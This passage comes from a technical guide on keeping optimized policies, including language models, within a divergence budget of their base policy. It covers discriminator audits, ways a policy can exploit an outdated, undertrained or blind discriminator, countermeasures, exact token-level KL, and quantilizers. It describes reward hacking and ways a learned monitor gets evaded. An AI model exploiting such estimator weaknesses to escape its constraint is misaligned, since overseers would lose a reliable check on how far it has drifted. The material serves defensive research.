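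The smallest detectable shift depends heavily on its type, so a single figure for an audit's power can be misleading. *Refereeing the Referees* (2024), which applies the same method to several statistical tests, found that comparing one coordinate at a time was often much more sensitive than the other tests, except to changes in the correlations between coordinates. For those, a Fréchet distance, the kind of measure behind FID, was about ten times as sensitive as the next best test when the data had a common scale.

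Because the engineer chooses the planted shifts, they also differ from the shifts that matter most, which are those that optimization found and the training discriminator missed. It also helps to audit a policy trained with no penalty, which should be far from the base. If the audit can't detect that policy's divergence, its other results are weak evidence.

If the audit finds no violation, the engineer should also report the audit's limits. For example, the engineer might report that five discriminators found no violation, and that the same audit detected 90% of planted shifts in which crawling rose from 1% to 10% but none of the planted three-feature shifts.

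### Cheaper checks

Some checks take minutes and need no new discriminator. Liu and colleagues note that the true density ratio averages exactly 1 over the base, so the average of e^d over fresh base samples should be close to 1. The sampling error of this average depends on the true χ², which is the variance of the ratio under the base. With 10,000 base samples and a χ² of 24.3, the standard error is 0.05, so an average of 1.5 would be a clear sign of error in d. With a χ² of 2,499, the standard error is 0.5, so an average of 1.5 could easily be due to chance.

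This check doesn't use the policy's samples, so a frozen discriminator can keep passing it as the policy changes. The average of e^(−d) over the policy's samples should also be 1 if the policy can produce everything the base can. In the earlier Gaussian example, the policy with mean (0, 4) gives 2.72, which shows that the discriminator is outdated. But the policy with mean (1, 4) passes both checks even though its true KL is 8.5 nats.

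Another check is to measure how much time the policy spends in state-action pairs that never occur in the base samples. In a small gridworld about watering tomatoes, Liu and colleagues checked trained policies against 1,000 trajectories from the base policy. A policy trained with Laidlaw and colleagues' method spent 0.025% of its discounted time in pairs absent from those trajectories. More thorough discriminator training reduced this to 0.003%. A pair can be absent from the sample and still be possible under the base policy, so the engineer needs the same figure for a second batch of base trajectories as a comparison.

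In an environment this small, counting can replace the discriminator. Liu and colleagues estimate each occupancy measure by adding up the discounted visits to every state-action pair, then calculate the chi-squared divergence from the ratio of the two estimates. In the 8-bit string example, a table of 256 counts would reveal the divergence that the three-bit discriminator did not detect. The method needs many visits per cell, because an empty cell in the base counts makes the estimate infinite.

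Simple statistics such as response length can also give formal lower bounds on divergence. If base responses average 300 tokens with a standard deviation of 100, and the policy's average is 500, then χ² is at least (200/100)² = 4. If 30% of the policy's responses are longer than the base's 99th percentile, KL is at least 0.78 nats. Someone who tries dozens of statistics will find some large differences by chance, so the final figures should come from samples that weren't used to choose the statistics.

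### Testing for repeated outputs

A policy may also produce too little variety, which a discriminator that judges one output at a time can easily miss. Arora and Zhang (2017), in *Do GANs actually learn the distribution?*, test for this using the birthday paradox. A random group of 23 people has a better than even chance of including two with the same birthday, and if a generator chooses evenly among N outputs, a batch of about √N is quite likely to contain a duplicate. They draw a batch of images, use a program to select the 20 most similar pairs, and check those pairs by eye for near-duplicates. If batches of size s often contain a near-duplicate, the generator has roughly s² distinct outputs.

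For a standard GAN trained on about 200,000 photographs of celebrities' faces, batches of 400 contained duplicates at least half the time, which suggests at most about 160,000 distinct faces. Another type of GAN needed batches of 1,000 to produce duplicates that often, which suggests about a million. For a GAN trained on ten classes of small images, the batch size needed ranged from 50 for cars and frogs to 500 for aeroplanes, birds, deer and ships. None of the duplicates checked closely matched a training image, so memorization wasn't the cause. Variety grew almost in proportion to the size of the discriminator before levelling off, which fits the theoretical result that a policy needs more distinct outputs to fool a larger network.

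The test can't distinguish a generally narrow policy from one that favours a single output. An output that appears 0.4% of the time would also produce a duplicate in about half of all batches of 400, even if everything else were unique, and the true KL could then be very small. The test also works poorly on blurry or noisy images, where people can't tell whether two are the same.

The base needs the same test, since it may also repeat outputs. For a policy like the one in the previous section, which repeats 10 billion stored base outputs, a batch would need about 118,000 samples to have an even chance of containing a duplicate.

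### Warning patterns in the training log

The training log can suggest where to look first, but each of these patterns also has an innocent explanation.

| Pattern | Possible problem | Innocent explanation | What helps to decide |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| The loss stays at 1.386 while the objective climbs | The discriminator is undertrained or can't represent the difference | The objective improves through changes that barely move the policy from the base | The squared gain in the objective, in base standard deviations, is a lower bound on χ² |
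| λ falls to zero | The measured divergence is too low, so the penalty has switched off | The best policy lies within the budget and needs no penalty | An objective that keeps climbing without a penalty is more suspicious than one that has levelled off |
| The measured divergence jumps when the discriminator is retrained | The old discriminator was out of date | The new one has memorized its training samples or hasn't finished training | A real difference persists on fresh samples and with a new random seed |

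Liu and colleagues attribute a loss that stayed near 1.4 in the traffic simulation to undertraining. The check in the first row is often decisive. If the objective has risen by two standard deviations, the true χ² is at least 4, so a discriminator that does no better than guessing must be failing to detect the divergence.

### When the audit becomes a target

An audit gradually becomes part of the optimization when a team uses it to choose among runs. Suppose an audit misses 20% of the runs that exceed the divergence budget. If the team trains ten such runs and the misses are independent, there is an 89% chance that at least one will pass.

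If the first audit missed the divergence by chance, a second audit with new samples and new discriminators will catch it in the chosen run 80% of the time. A second audit of the same design won't help if the first passed the run because its discriminators can't represent that kind of shift. A team that keeps adjusting its training settings until runs pass will tend to end up with such shifts, even though no policy was trained against the audit. Methods for safely reusing test data limit errors due to chance, but they don't help the discriminators detect shifts they can't represent.

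The team should therefore reserve some architectures, inputs and base samples for a final audit, and run it only on the policy it has chosen. The report should state how many runs the team audited before that. If the chosen policy fails, the team can't reuse the same audit as the final check on the next candidate, because its result would then have helped select that candidate.

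## Making the estimate harder to game during training

An audit measures a policy only after training has ended. During training, the engineer can make the divergence estimate harder to game. The usual first step is to co-train the discriminator, updating it on new samples as the policy changes. In Chi and colleagues' experiment, this was enough to stop the collapse that followed freezing the discriminator. But a co-trained discriminator can still give too low an estimate because it has had too few updates, lags behind the policy, lacks an input or has memorized its data. Each of the seven measures below helps with some of these causes.

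### Training the discriminator for longer

Laidlaw and colleagues' method undertrained the discriminator, so Liu and colleagues trained the same network, which has two hidden layers of 256 units, for much longer in each round of policy training.

| Simulator | Passes over the batch | Batch size | Minibatch size | Gradient steps per round, roughly | Total training time |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
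| Traffic | 200 | 40,000 | 16,384 | 500 | 10 hours, up from 5 |
| Diabetes | 20 | 100,000 | 1,024 | 2,000 | 37 hours, up from 7 |
| Pandemic | 15 | 3,860 | 64 | 900 | 19 hours, up from 14 |

The times are for a single consumer graphics card. The number of passes can be misleading, since the traffic discriminator makes the most passes but takes the fewest gradient steps.

With the new schedule, the traffic discriminator's loss fell from about 1.4 to below 0.2 within a round. On fresh samples, a loss of 0.2 would imply a JS divergence of at least 0.59, close to the maximum of 0.69. But Liu and colleagues plotted the loss during training, so memorization may explain part of the drop.

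In the diabetes and pandemic simulators, longer training hardly improved the discriminator's loss, so training was stopped early to save time. The loss can level off because the policy is close to the base policy or because the discriminator can't find the difference. A planted shift like those used in the audit helps to tell which. Before the run, the engineer plants a shift whose true divergence equals the budget and trains the discriminator on it. If the bound on held-out samples reaches, say, 80% of the budget, the number of gradient steps it took is a reasonable minimum for each round. If the bound never gets that high, more training won't help.

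Training the discriminator longer improved the worst-case reward of Laidlaw and colleagues' method in all three simulators, but the true reward fell in the traffic simulator. This is likely because the divergence estimates rose while the penalty weight stayed the same, which tightened the constraint. An engineer who improves the discriminator should therefore retune the weight.

Liu and colleagues' error bound, which shrinks with the fourth root of the sample size, depends on three strong assumptions. The discriminator class must contain the true log ratio, training must find the member of the class with the lowest loss on the sample, and the ratio must lie between two positive constants everywhere. The last condition excludes states that the base never visits, although those states were the reason for training longer. Liu and colleagues suggest clipping the estimated ratio as one way to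 enforce this condition, but clipping does not change the true ratio.

The constants in the bound are also too large for practical use. In the ramp example, the estimated and true ratios both lie between about 0.5 and 50, so the error can't exceed about 49.5. But with 40,000 samples per side, 95% confidence and the most favourable assumption about the size of the discriminator class, the bound on the average error is about 2,100. Getting it down to 1 would take around 10^18 samples. The theorem shows how the error shrinks as data grows, but at practical sample sizes it can't guarantee that an estimate is accurate.

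### Keeping the discriminator up to date

Between updates, a co-trained discriminator goes out of date like a frozen one, and its estimate is too low by the policy's KL divergence from the version it last trained on. Smaller policy steps and more frequent discriminator updates reduce this error. In the Gaussian example, the error grows with the square of the distance the policy moves, so ten policy updates of 0.001 nats each, all in the same direction, add up to 0.1 nats. That is probably acceptable with a budget of 1 nat, but a hundred such updates would add up to 10 nats.

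Reinforcement learning software usually limits the size of each policy update using the KL divergence between the old and new action probabilities, which can be a poor guide to how far the occupancy measure moves. Liu and colleagues set a target of 0.02 nats per update for the traffic policy. In the first section's example, a car's probability of stopping permanently rises from 0.1% to 1% per step. This changes the action probabilities by at most 0.014 nats, so a single update could make the whole change within that target. The occupancy measures before and after the change, however, differ by about 0.55 nats.

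Measuring the lag directly is safer. The engineer draws samples from the current policy, computes the KL lower bound on them with the old discriminator, retrains the discriminator on a separate set of samples, and computes the bound again. If the bound typically jumps by more than a tenth of the budget, the policy is moving too far between discriminator updates.

Frequent updates can cause a different problem, cycling. The policies described earlier block the ramp half the time, either by stopping or by crawling. While the policy stops, the discriminator learns to penalize stopping but not crawling, so the policy switches to crawling. The discriminator then learns to penalize crawling and may lose what it learned about stopping, which lets the policy switch back. The estimated KL drops after every switch, but the true KL stays at 1.62 nats.

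A replay pool counters this by keeping samples from past policies and mixing them with current ones to train the discriminator. If half the samples come from the stopping policy and half from the crawling policy, a perfect discriminator estimates a ratio of 25 for both behaviours. The measured KL is then 1.27 nats for either policy, so both exceed a budget of 1 nat.

The pool also makes the reading slightly wrong by design. Let w be the current policy's share of the samples and R the mixture. A perfect discriminator learns ln R/Q, and its average over the current policy's outputs is

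measured KL = KL(P‖Q) − KL(P‖R), where KL(P‖R) ≤ ln(1/w)

The inequality holds because R is at least w times P everywhere. With w = ½, the reading is at most 0.69 nats too low. If the policy returns to an earlier version that makes up a tenth of the pool, the reading is at most 2.3 nats too low, even before the discriminator has seen any new samples. The pool therefore keeps large divergences from going undetected, but its reading is too imprecise to enforce a tight budget. An engineer can train one discriminator on the pool and another on current samples only, and use the higher reading.

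These guarantees assume a perfect discriminator. Neither Liu and colleagues nor the next study used a pool, so neither provides evidence on how well a pool works with real networks.

In *Generative Adversarial Post-Training Mitigates Reward Hacking in Live Human-AI Music Interaction*, Wu, Brade and colleagues (2025) tested a co-trained discriminator with a different update schedule. Their policy accompanies a melody with chords in real time. When they trained it to maximize harmony with the melody, it repeated a few safe chords. They added a discriminator that compares the policy's chord sequences with those in a dataset of songs, and rewarded the policy for sequences the discriminator rated as realistic.

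For the first 200 steps, they updated the discriminator once for every five policy updates. After that, they updated it only when the policy's average realism reward over three policy updates exceeded 1.0, which roughly means the discriminator gave the policy's chords a 63% chance of being real. They held the discriminator back because one that is too strong gives every output nearly the same low reward, which leaves the policy without a useful signal about which changes would help.

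This seems to conflict with Liu and colleagues' advice to train the discriminator more, but part of the difficulty comes from the reward formula, −ln(1 − D), where D is the estimated probability that a sequence is real. Two sequences with D of 0.1% and 0.01% get almost identical rewards, 0.0010 and 0.0001. A KL penalty uses d instead, which is 6.9 for the first and 9.2 for the second, so it still favors the sequence closer to the data. Under a divergence budget, a strong discriminator is therefore less of a problem for the policy, and training it less would make its estimates out of date.

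In simulated sessions, Wu and colleagues' policy played more varied chords than the same policy trained without the discriminator, and still harmonized well with the melody. Twelve experienced musicians also rated it higher than a reproduction of an earlier system on speed of adaptation and their sense of control, though that system differed in other ways too. These comparisons support co-training but don't isolate the effect of the update schedule.

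### Using the largest of several readings

Training several discriminators makes it harder for the policy to benefit from one network's accidental errors. The engineer can train five networks from different random starting weights, compute a KL lower bound for each on fresh samples, and use the largest as the measured divergence. If the averages are exact, the largest of several lower bounds is still a lower bound. The engineer can also combine the networks by taking the highest d for each output and using the result in the Donsker–Varadhan formula, which accepts any function.

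In the earlier example of 100 equally good candidate policies, each with a true KL of 1.62 nats, the lowest reading was around 0.87. Using the largest reading from five independent discriminators for each candidate would raise that lowest reading to around 1.5. But a typical reading would then be about 0.35 nats too high, which uses up some of the budget.

This calculation assumes independent errors. If 80% of the variance in the errors is shared by all five networks, the lowest reading is only about 1.1. If none of the networks can represent a difference, adding more of them has no effect, so a thousand three-bit discriminators would still measure zero divergence for the policy that writes only codewords.

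*Helping or Herding?* (Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues, 2023) found that ensembles of reward models generalized better when the models differed in pretraining as well as fine-tuning. Even these ensembles didn't eliminate reward hacking, because all the models sometimes made similar errors. Liu and colleagues tried five reward models fine-tuned from one small pretrained model with different random seeds, and optimizing their average improved true reward only slightly over the base policy. This suggests that changing the random seed provides little diversity, though it doesn't directly test using the largest divergence estimate, which is more cautious than averaging.

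Varying the estimators' architectures, inputs and training samples is more useful than adding random seeds, as long as the engineer reserves some designs for the final audit.

### Choosing what the discriminator sees

A discriminator can't measure changes in something it doesn't observe. Wu and colleagues gave theirs the chords without the melody so that it would learn what realistic chord sequences look like in general and still work with new melodies. A policy could then play realistic chords that clash with the melody without raising the discriminator's estimate. Their system uses a separate harmony reward to discourage this.

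Under a divergence budget, the omission could hide a large divergence. Suppose half of all melodies are in one key and half in another, and the base plays a chord that fits the melody's key 90% of the time. If the optimized policy does so only 10% of the time, each type of chord still makes up half of the output. The KL is then zero when measured from chords alone, but 0.8 · ln 9, or 1.76 nats, when measured from melody and chords together.

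Giving the discriminator all the available information can cause false alarms instead. In *Task-Relevant Adversarial Imitation Learning*, Zolna, Reed and colleagues (2019) studied robots that learn from camera images of human demonstrations, with a discriminator's output as the reward. They found that discriminators tend to pick up visual details unrelated to the task. The reward then no longer helps the robot improve.

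Irrelevant differences also use up part of a divergence budget. Suppose 80% of the base trips were in daylight, but only 20% of the optimized policy's trips were. Even if driving behaviour is identical, the true KL between the two sets of observations is 0.83 nats. A budget of 1 nat would leave only 0.17 for changes in driving. With a budget of 0.5 nats, no change in driving could satisfy the constraint, so λ would rise at every update.

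Zolna and colleagues' remedy was to constrain the discriminator during training to do no better than chance on a chosen set of images in which any difference between human and robot is irrelevant, such as the opening frames of each episode. This works only if the engineer chooses the set well. If the set includes something the policy can influence, the discriminator will learn to ignore a real change.

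Matching the conditions is safer when possible. In the traffic case, the engineer can run both policies with the same mix of daylight and darkness. For a language model, the discriminator can compare responses to the same prompts, as in Chi and colleagues' experiment. If matching isn't possible, running the base policy under the optimized policy's conditions shows how much of the estimate comes from the conditions alone.

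In general, the discriminator should receive every variable that the true reward might depend on, including context such as the melody. The engineer can leave out a variable if the policy can't influence it and the right behaviour doesn't depend on it. For example, the engineer can't leave out daylight if people ought to drive differently at night.

### Limiting how quickly the output can change

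An unrestricted network can have steep slopes, so a small change in the policy's outputs can lower the reading a great deal. A Lipschitz limit prevents this. A discriminator T satisfies the limit K if

|T(x) − T(y)| ≤ K · (distance between x and y)

for every pair of inputs. If the policy's outputs move by an average distance of 0.1 and K is 1, the average of T can fall by at most 0.1.

The two common ways to impose the limit are a gradient penalty and spectral normalization. A gradient penalty adds a term to the discriminator's loss when its slope at sampled points differs from a target value. It is flexible, but it controls the slope only near those points, and the policy's outputs may move away from them. Spectral normalization divides each weight matrix by its largest stretching factor, so that no layer can increase the distance between two inputs. With standard activation functions,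 this limits the slope everywhere and adds little computation.

The limit controls how quickly the reading changes but doesn't make it accurate. A discriminator that outputs zero everywhere satisfies any such limit, yet its reading is zero for every policy. The frozen discriminator in the Gaussian example, d = x₁ − ½, has a slope of 1 everywhere, so it satisfies the limit K = 1, but its reading was −3.5 nats for the policy at (−3, 4), where the true KL is 12.5 nats.

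A strict limit can even make the reading worse. Since ln E_Q[e^T] is at least E_Q[T], the Donsker–Varadhan bound satisfies

E_P[T] − ln E_Q[e^T] ≤ E_P[T] − E_Q[T] ≤ K · W(P, Q)

where W is the Wasserstein distance. Take two one-dimensional normal distributions with standard deviation 0.1 and means 1 apart. Their KL is 50 nats and their Wasserstein distance is 1, so with K = 1 the bound can't exceed 1 nat. To detect a violation of a budget of ε nats, the outputs must move an average distance of at least ε/K. The engineer should choose K so that this distance is smaller than any change that matters, taking the scale of the inputs into account.

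*Generative Adversarial Model-Based Optimization via Source Critic Regularization* (Yao, Gardner and colleagues, 2024) uses a smoothness-limited network for a related problem. Suppose chemists have measured a property for a fixed set of molecules and can't test new ones during the search. They train a model to predict the property and search for molecules with high predicted values. Far from the measured molecules, the predictions can be much too high, so the search tends to end on molecules whose property the model overestimates.

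Yao and colleagues add a source critic c, a discriminator with a Lipschitz limit that learns to give high values to the original designs and low values to the proposed ones. They require each proposed design z to satisfy

E_Q[c] − c(z) ≤ 0

so every proposal must look at least as typical as the average original design. This differs from a budget on an average, where one output with a very low d can offset many that are too far from the base.

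At each stage, the algorithm tries 200 settings that cover penalty weights from zero to about 200. For each one, it finds a design where the pull of the predicted property roughly balances that of the critic. It then chooses the weight using the dual of the constrained problem, a standard way to turn a constraint into a penalty, rather than a running count of violations. The search uses random samples and the problem isn't convex, so the chosen weight doesn't guarantee that every proposal meets the constraint. The algorithm also retrains the critic from time to time as the proposals change.

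They compared methods by their average rank over a set of design tasks from several scientific fields, where 1 is best. When each method could submit one design for evaluation, theirs averaged 3.8 and the next best 5.5. With 128 designs per method, the figures were 3.0 and 4.6. An average rank of 3 or 4 still means that other methods often beat it on individual tasks. Because the ranks measure the quality of the designs rather than their distance from the original data, they are only indirect evidence that the critic measures divergence well.

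### Telescoping when the distributions barely overlap

When P and Q are far apart, a classifier can separate them almost perfectly and still get the ratio badly wrong. Let Q be a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and let P be the same but with mean 8. The true log ratio is 8x − 32, and the true KL is 32 nats. A discriminator that outputs half the true log ratio, 4x − 16, has the same decision boundary and so labels every sample the same way, but its plug-in KL is 16 nats.

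The two discriminators' losses are about 0.0002 and 0.0004. Almost all of the difference comes from samples near the midpoint between the two means. A set of 10,000 samples from each distribution will often contain none on the wrong side of that midpoint, and such a set provides little information for learning the correct scale.

Rhodes, Xu and Gutmann (2020), in *Telescoping Density-Ratio Estimation*, found that ordinary classifiers failed in this way once the KL exceeded tens of nats. Their solution is to insert intermediate distributions between P and Q and train a discriminator for each neighbouring pair. With three intermediate distributions,

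P/Q = P/W₁ · W₁/W₂ · W₂/W₃ · W₃/Q

so the log ratios add up. In the example, the intermediate distributions can have means of 6, 4 and 2. Each pair of neighbours has a KL of 2 nats, and the best classifier for each pair is right only 84% of the time, so there are plenty of samples in the region of overlap.

For numerical data, an intermediate sample can be a weighted combination of a base sample and an optimized one:

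x = √(1 − a²) · x_Q + a · x_P

Setting a to 0.25, 0.5 and 0.75 gives normal distributions with the means above. Text can't be averaged in this way, but an engineer can get intermediate distributions by saving samples from successive versions of the policy during training.

Rhodes and colleagues report substantial improvements over single classifiers in tasks such as estimating mutual information. No policy was trained to lower the estimate in those tasks, and the method has a weakness that a policy could exploit. The measured KL is an average over samples from P, so every discriminator in the chain has to evaluate those samples, even if it never trained on similar ones. At x = 8, the four correct log ratios are 2, 6, 10 and 14. The largest comes from a discriminator trained on distributions with means of 2 and 0, so almost half of the total depends on extrapolation.

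Telescoping is rarely worth using for a budget of 1 or 2 nats, because a policy within that budget still overlaps substantially with the base. It is more useful for budgets of tens of nats, or for estimating how far a policy has moved from the base after exceeding a small budget. It doesn't remove McAllester and Stratos's limit on guaranteed lower bounds, since the telescoped value is an estimate without such a guarantee.

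### Fresh samples and reusable holdouts

A discriminator that keeps training on the same base samples can memorize them, and the policy can then move to wherever the discriminator's output on new samples is too low. Liu and colleagues' algorithm, as written, uses a single batch of base samples collected before training starts. With 250 rounds in the traffic simulator and 200 passes per round, a discriminator that kept its weights between rounds would train on each base sample 50,000 times.

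The best remedy is to draw new base samples in each round. In the traffic simulator, this would require 40,000 extra samples per round, or 10 million in all, roughly doubling the amount of simulation.

Wu and colleagues instead reduce overfitting with label smoothing, which replaces the labels 1 and 0 with less certain values, such as 0.9 and 0.1. This biases the estimate low, because with those labels the estimated ratio P/Q cannot exceed 9, however large the true ratio is. For the ramp policy that stops half the time, a perfectly trained discriminator would then give a plug-in KL of 0.75 nats instead of 1.61, so the policy would appear to meet a budget of 1 nat. The engineer can reverse the bias with a formula, but the correction becomes very sensitive to small errors as the estimated ratio approaches 9. It is simpler to avoid label smoothing in any discriminator whose estimate is checked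 against a budget.

If the base exists only as a fixed dataset, such as recorded trips, the engineer can set part of it aside as a holdout. But every decision based on the holdout, such as when to stop training or which discriminator to keep, makes later results on it less reliable. Dwork, Feldman and colleagues (2015) demonstrate this in *The Reusable Holdout* with randomly labeled data, on which no classifier could be right more than 50% of the time. An analyst who used the holdout to help choose 500 of 10,000 features got a classifier that appeared 63% accurate on that holdout.

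Their method limits how much information the holdout reveals:

1. Compute the quantity of interest, such as accuracy, on both the training data and the holdout.
2. If the two values differ by less than a threshold with some random noise added, report the training value.
3. Otherwise, report the holdout value with random noise added, and deduct one from a fixed quota.
4. When the quota runs out, stop using the holdout.

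As long as the discriminator isn't overfitting, the engineer learns almost nothing new about the holdout and can keep using it.

The guarantee covers averages of quantities between 0 and 1, so it doesn't apply directly to the average of d or e^d. The engineer can instead apply it to the shares of optimized and base samples that the discriminator labels as optimized, then convert those shares into a lower bound on KL with the formula from the previous section. The added noise makes this method unsuitable for very rare behaviours. With noise of about 1 percentage point, the engineer can't tell whether the base does something 0.01% or 1% of the time. The method also doesn't address lag or missing inputs.

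### What to adopt first

The choice of inputs comes first because it takes almost no computation and a mistake there undermines everything else. Most of the other measures are worth adding only when a check shows they are needed.

| Order | Measure | When to add it | Extra cost |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | Choose the inputs and match the conditions | Always | Mostly the engineer's time |
| 2 | Draw fresh base samples, or use a reusable holdout | Always | Up to twice the sampling; for a holdout, less training data |
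| 3 | Take smaller policy steps and keep a replay pool | Readings jump after retraining, or the policy returns to old behaviours | Slower progress and some storage |
| 4 | Limit the slope with spectral normalization | Readings change sharply when outputs barely change | Very little computation, but a risk of low readings |
| 5 | Train the discriminator for longer | More training raises the bound on fresh samples | 1.4 to 5 times the total training time in Liu and colleagues' simulators |
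| 6 | Use several different discriminators | Discriminators disagree by a large part of the budget | One more discriminator's training for each network added |
| 7 | Telescope the ratio | The budget or the suspected divergence is in the tens of nats | One discriminator per pair of neighbours, plus intermediate samples |

Combining measures multiplies the added training time. In the diabetes simulator, training the discriminator for longer added about 30 hours, bringing the total to 37. Training five discriminators one after another on the same schedule would raise the total to about 157 hours. It therefore makes sense to find a schedule that works for one network before adding others.

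After each change, the engineer should repeat the planted-shift test, using a shift whose divergence equals the budget. If the discriminators still miss shifts that matter after all feasible measures are in place, they can't enforce that budget, and the engineer needs another way to limit the policy.

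## Budgets that need no discriminator

Engineers need a discriminator only when they can't compute the ratio P/Q. If the probabilities under both P and Q are available, or if they build P by selecting from the base's outputs, they can calculate the exact divergence or an upper bound on it, and optimization can't make either one wrong. However, some of the bounds are so loose that they rule out useful policies, and even an exact budget only limits the distance from whatever base the engineers chose.

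### Language models: adding up token probabilities

A language model writes one token at a time and gives each possible token a probability based on the text so far. The probability of a whole response is the product of these, so its log ratio is a sum:

ln P(response)/Q(response) = Σ_t ln P(token t | earlier text)/Q(token t | earlier text)

Suppose the optimized model gives the three tokens of a short answer probabilities of 0.5, 0.9 and 0.4, and the base model gives them 0.25, 0.9 and 0.1. The answer's log ratio is ln 2 + 0 + ln 4, or 2.08 nats. The KL divergence is the average of this log ratio over responses from the optimized model.

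Some sampling error remains. If log ratios have a standard deviation of 5 nats, an average over 1,000 responses has a standard error of 0.16 nats. But the formula is correct for every response, so there is no systematic error for the optimizer to exploit. Rare responses also do little harm to the estimate, since a behaviour that occurs once in 100,000 responses would need a log ratio of 10,000 nats to add 0.1 nats.

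Chi-squared is harder to measure even with exact probabilities, because it averages the ratio itself. As in the earlier example, one very rare kind of response can add 100 to χ² even though it would probably not appear among 40,000 samples.

Laidlaw and colleagues prove that for language models, a divergence between response distributions is also a divergence between occupancy measures. If the prompt is the state and the whole response is a single action, the occupancy divergence equals the divergence between the response distributions, averaged over prompts, for every divergence in the *f-GAN* family. If each token is a separate action, the result covers only KL, and the occupancy KL is the discounted sum of the per-token KLs. Without discounting, that sum is the KL between whole responses.

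The token version requires that an action always lead to the same next state and that only one sequence of actions lead to each state. Text generation meets both conditions because the state is the text so far. Laidlaw and colleagues expect the equivalence to fail when models are trained on multi-turn conversations or tool use. For example, a search engine may return different results for the same query.

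As long as the search engine responds to both models in the same way, the probability of each result appears in both P and Q and cancels from the ratio. Adding up the log ratios of the model's own tokens therefore still gives the KL between whole transcripts. This can be larger than the KL between the situations the two models bring about, since many different transcripts can leave the same file on a disk. It can't be smaller, because ignoring the details of a transcript can't increase KL.

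### Policies in a shared environment

The same reasoning gives an upper bound for any two policies with known action probabilities that start from the same states in the same environment. Let k_t be the KL between the two policies' action probabilities at step t, averaged over the states that the optimized policy reaches at that step. The derivation has three steps:

1. Compare whole histories up to step t. The environment's probabilities cancel, so the KL between histories is k_0 + k_1 + … + k_t.
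2. Keep only the last state and action of each history. This can't increase the KL, so the KL between the two policies' state-action pairs at step t is at most the same sum.
3. Average over steps. An occupancy measure is a mixture of the distributions at each step, with weights (1 − γ)γ^t. KL is convex, so the KL between two mixtures is at most the weighted average of the KLs between their parts.

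Each k_t counts towards step t and every later step, and the weights of those steps add up to γ^t. Therefore:

KL(P‖Q) ≤ Σ_t γ^t · k_t

With 0.01 nats per step and γ = 0.99, the bound is 0.01/(1 − 0.99) = 1 nat. Samples alone could not provide this upper bound, but an engineer can estimate it by running the optimized policy and looking up both policies' probabilities in each state.

The bound is looser when the changes don't accumulate. For the car whose chance of stopping permanently rises from 0.1% to 1% per step, the bound is 0.71 nats and the true KL is about 0.55 nats. Suppose instead that a car chooses between two lanes independently at each step, with no effect on later steps. If the base policy picks the left lane 50% of the time and the optimized policy picks it 57% of the time, the bound is 0.98 nats but the true KL is 0.0098 nats.

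The bound cannot be looser than it is in the second case. For policies that depend only on the current state, the occupancy KL is the KL between the states visited plus the average KL between the actions taken in them. The occupancy KL is therefore at least (1 − γ) · Σ_t γ^t · k_t, so the bound is too high by a factor of at most 1/(1 − γ), which is 100 here.

That lower limit is the averaged per-step KL, so a budget on the average caps the lower limit but not the quantity it bounds. Laidlaw and colleagues prove in Theorem A.5 that a penalty on the average can't guarantee an improvement, the result mentioned in the first section. The theorem covers every divergence in the family and any increasing function of the average.

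Their counterexample has four states, and the policy has a meaningful choice in only one. It can stay in that state, which is good, or move permanently to a bad one. The proxy reward ranks the bad state above the good one, while the other two states keep its overall correlation with the true reward at r. The base policy leaves the good state with probability 1 − γ per step, and the harmful policy leaves twice as often. With γ = 0.99 and r = 0.8, the harmful policy gains 0.033 standard deviations of proxy reward and loses the same amount of true reward. Its averaged KL is only 0.00013 nats, so it scores higher than the base policy at any penalty weight below about 250. With γ = 0.999, the threshold rises to about 2,600. If the penalty uses the summed KL instead, the threshold stays between 2.5 and 2.6.

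Using the sum fixes the dependence on the horizon but doesn't guarantee improvement, because Laidlaw and colleagues' guarantee needs χ². Per-step chi-squared values multiply along a history instead of adding. If they are at most c in every state, the same three steps give

χ²(P‖Q) ≤ (1 − γ)(1 + c) / (1 − γ(1 + c)) − 1

which is finite only when c is below (1 − γ)/γ. With γ = 0.99, a c of 0.005 gives a bound of 0.99, but anything above about 0.0101 gives no bound at all. The car that stops more often has a per-step value of 0.081, so the formula gives no limit for it, although its true occupancy χ² is about 2.

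Experiments by Laidlaw and colleagues give some idea of how much true reward is lost by using per-step KL instead of a learned estimate. They trained some policies with a penalty on per-step action KL and others with a penalty on occupancy KL, which a discriminator estimated. The table gives the median true reward over five runs at each penalty's best weight, where higher is better.

| Simulator | Base policy | Per-step action KL | Learned occupancy KL |
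| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Traffic | −2,280 | −1,330 | −1,250 |
| Pandemic | −12.26 | −12.20 | −11.73 |
| Diabetes | −72,600 | −73,400 | −48,900 |
| Tomato-watering gridworld | 5.86 | 6.33 | 6.86 |

Averaging instead of summing makes no difference here, because within one simulator it only rescales the weight. In traffic, the per-step penalty did only slightly worse than the learned estimate. In the diabetes simulator, it produced no improvement over the base, while the learned estimate allowed a large one. The learned estimate did better in all four cases despite being open to gaming. However, an engineer who could not see the true reward would not have known which weight was best.

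### Selecting from the base's own outputs

The previous two methods need the base's probabilities, but selection only requires drawing outputs from the base and scoring them, so it works even for generators whose density can't be computed.

Jessica Taylor proposed a selection rule called a quantilizer while at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI). It ranks the base's outputs by the objective and picks one at random from the top fraction q, in proportion to its base probability. This is the same filtering that the first section used to explain KL budgets, and P/Q is never above 1/q. For any cost c(x) that is never negative,

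E_P[c] ≤ (1/q) · E_Q[c]

In the examples from MIRI's *New paper* (2015), which announced the work, the expected cost is at most 10 times the base's for the top 10% and at most 100 times for the top 1%. The engineer doesn't need to know what the cost is. Taylor also proved that no other rule with the same cap on P/Q gets a higher average score, as *When to use quantilization* explains.

In practice, an engineer can draw N outputs and choose at random among the best k. Each of the N draws has at most a 1/k chance of being chosen, so P(x) is at most N/k times Q(x). With k = 1, this is best-of-n sampling, which a comment in *Explained simply quantilizers* calls simpler than quantilizing and almost as good.

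The KL of best-of-n follows from the scores' ranks. Let u be the share of base outputs that score below a given output. Under the base, u is uniform between 0 and 1. The best of n has density n·u^(n−1), because the other n − 1 draws must all score lower and any of the n could be the winner. This density is the ratio P/Q, so

KL(P‖Q) = ∫ n·u^(n−1) · ln( n·u^(n−1) ) du = ln n − (n − 1)/n

where the integral runs from 0 to 1. If several outputs can have the same score, the KL is at most this value. For n = 16, it is 2.77 − 0.94 = 1.84 nats. The corresponding formula for χ² is n²/(2n − 1) − 1, which gives 7.3.

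| Rule | Largest P/Q | KL, nats | χ² | Average score percentile |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Best of 16 | 16 | 1.84 | 7.3 | 94 |
| Random choice from the top 1/16 | 16 | 2.77 | 15 | 97 |
| Random choice from the top 16% | 6.3 | 1.84 | 5.3 | 92 |

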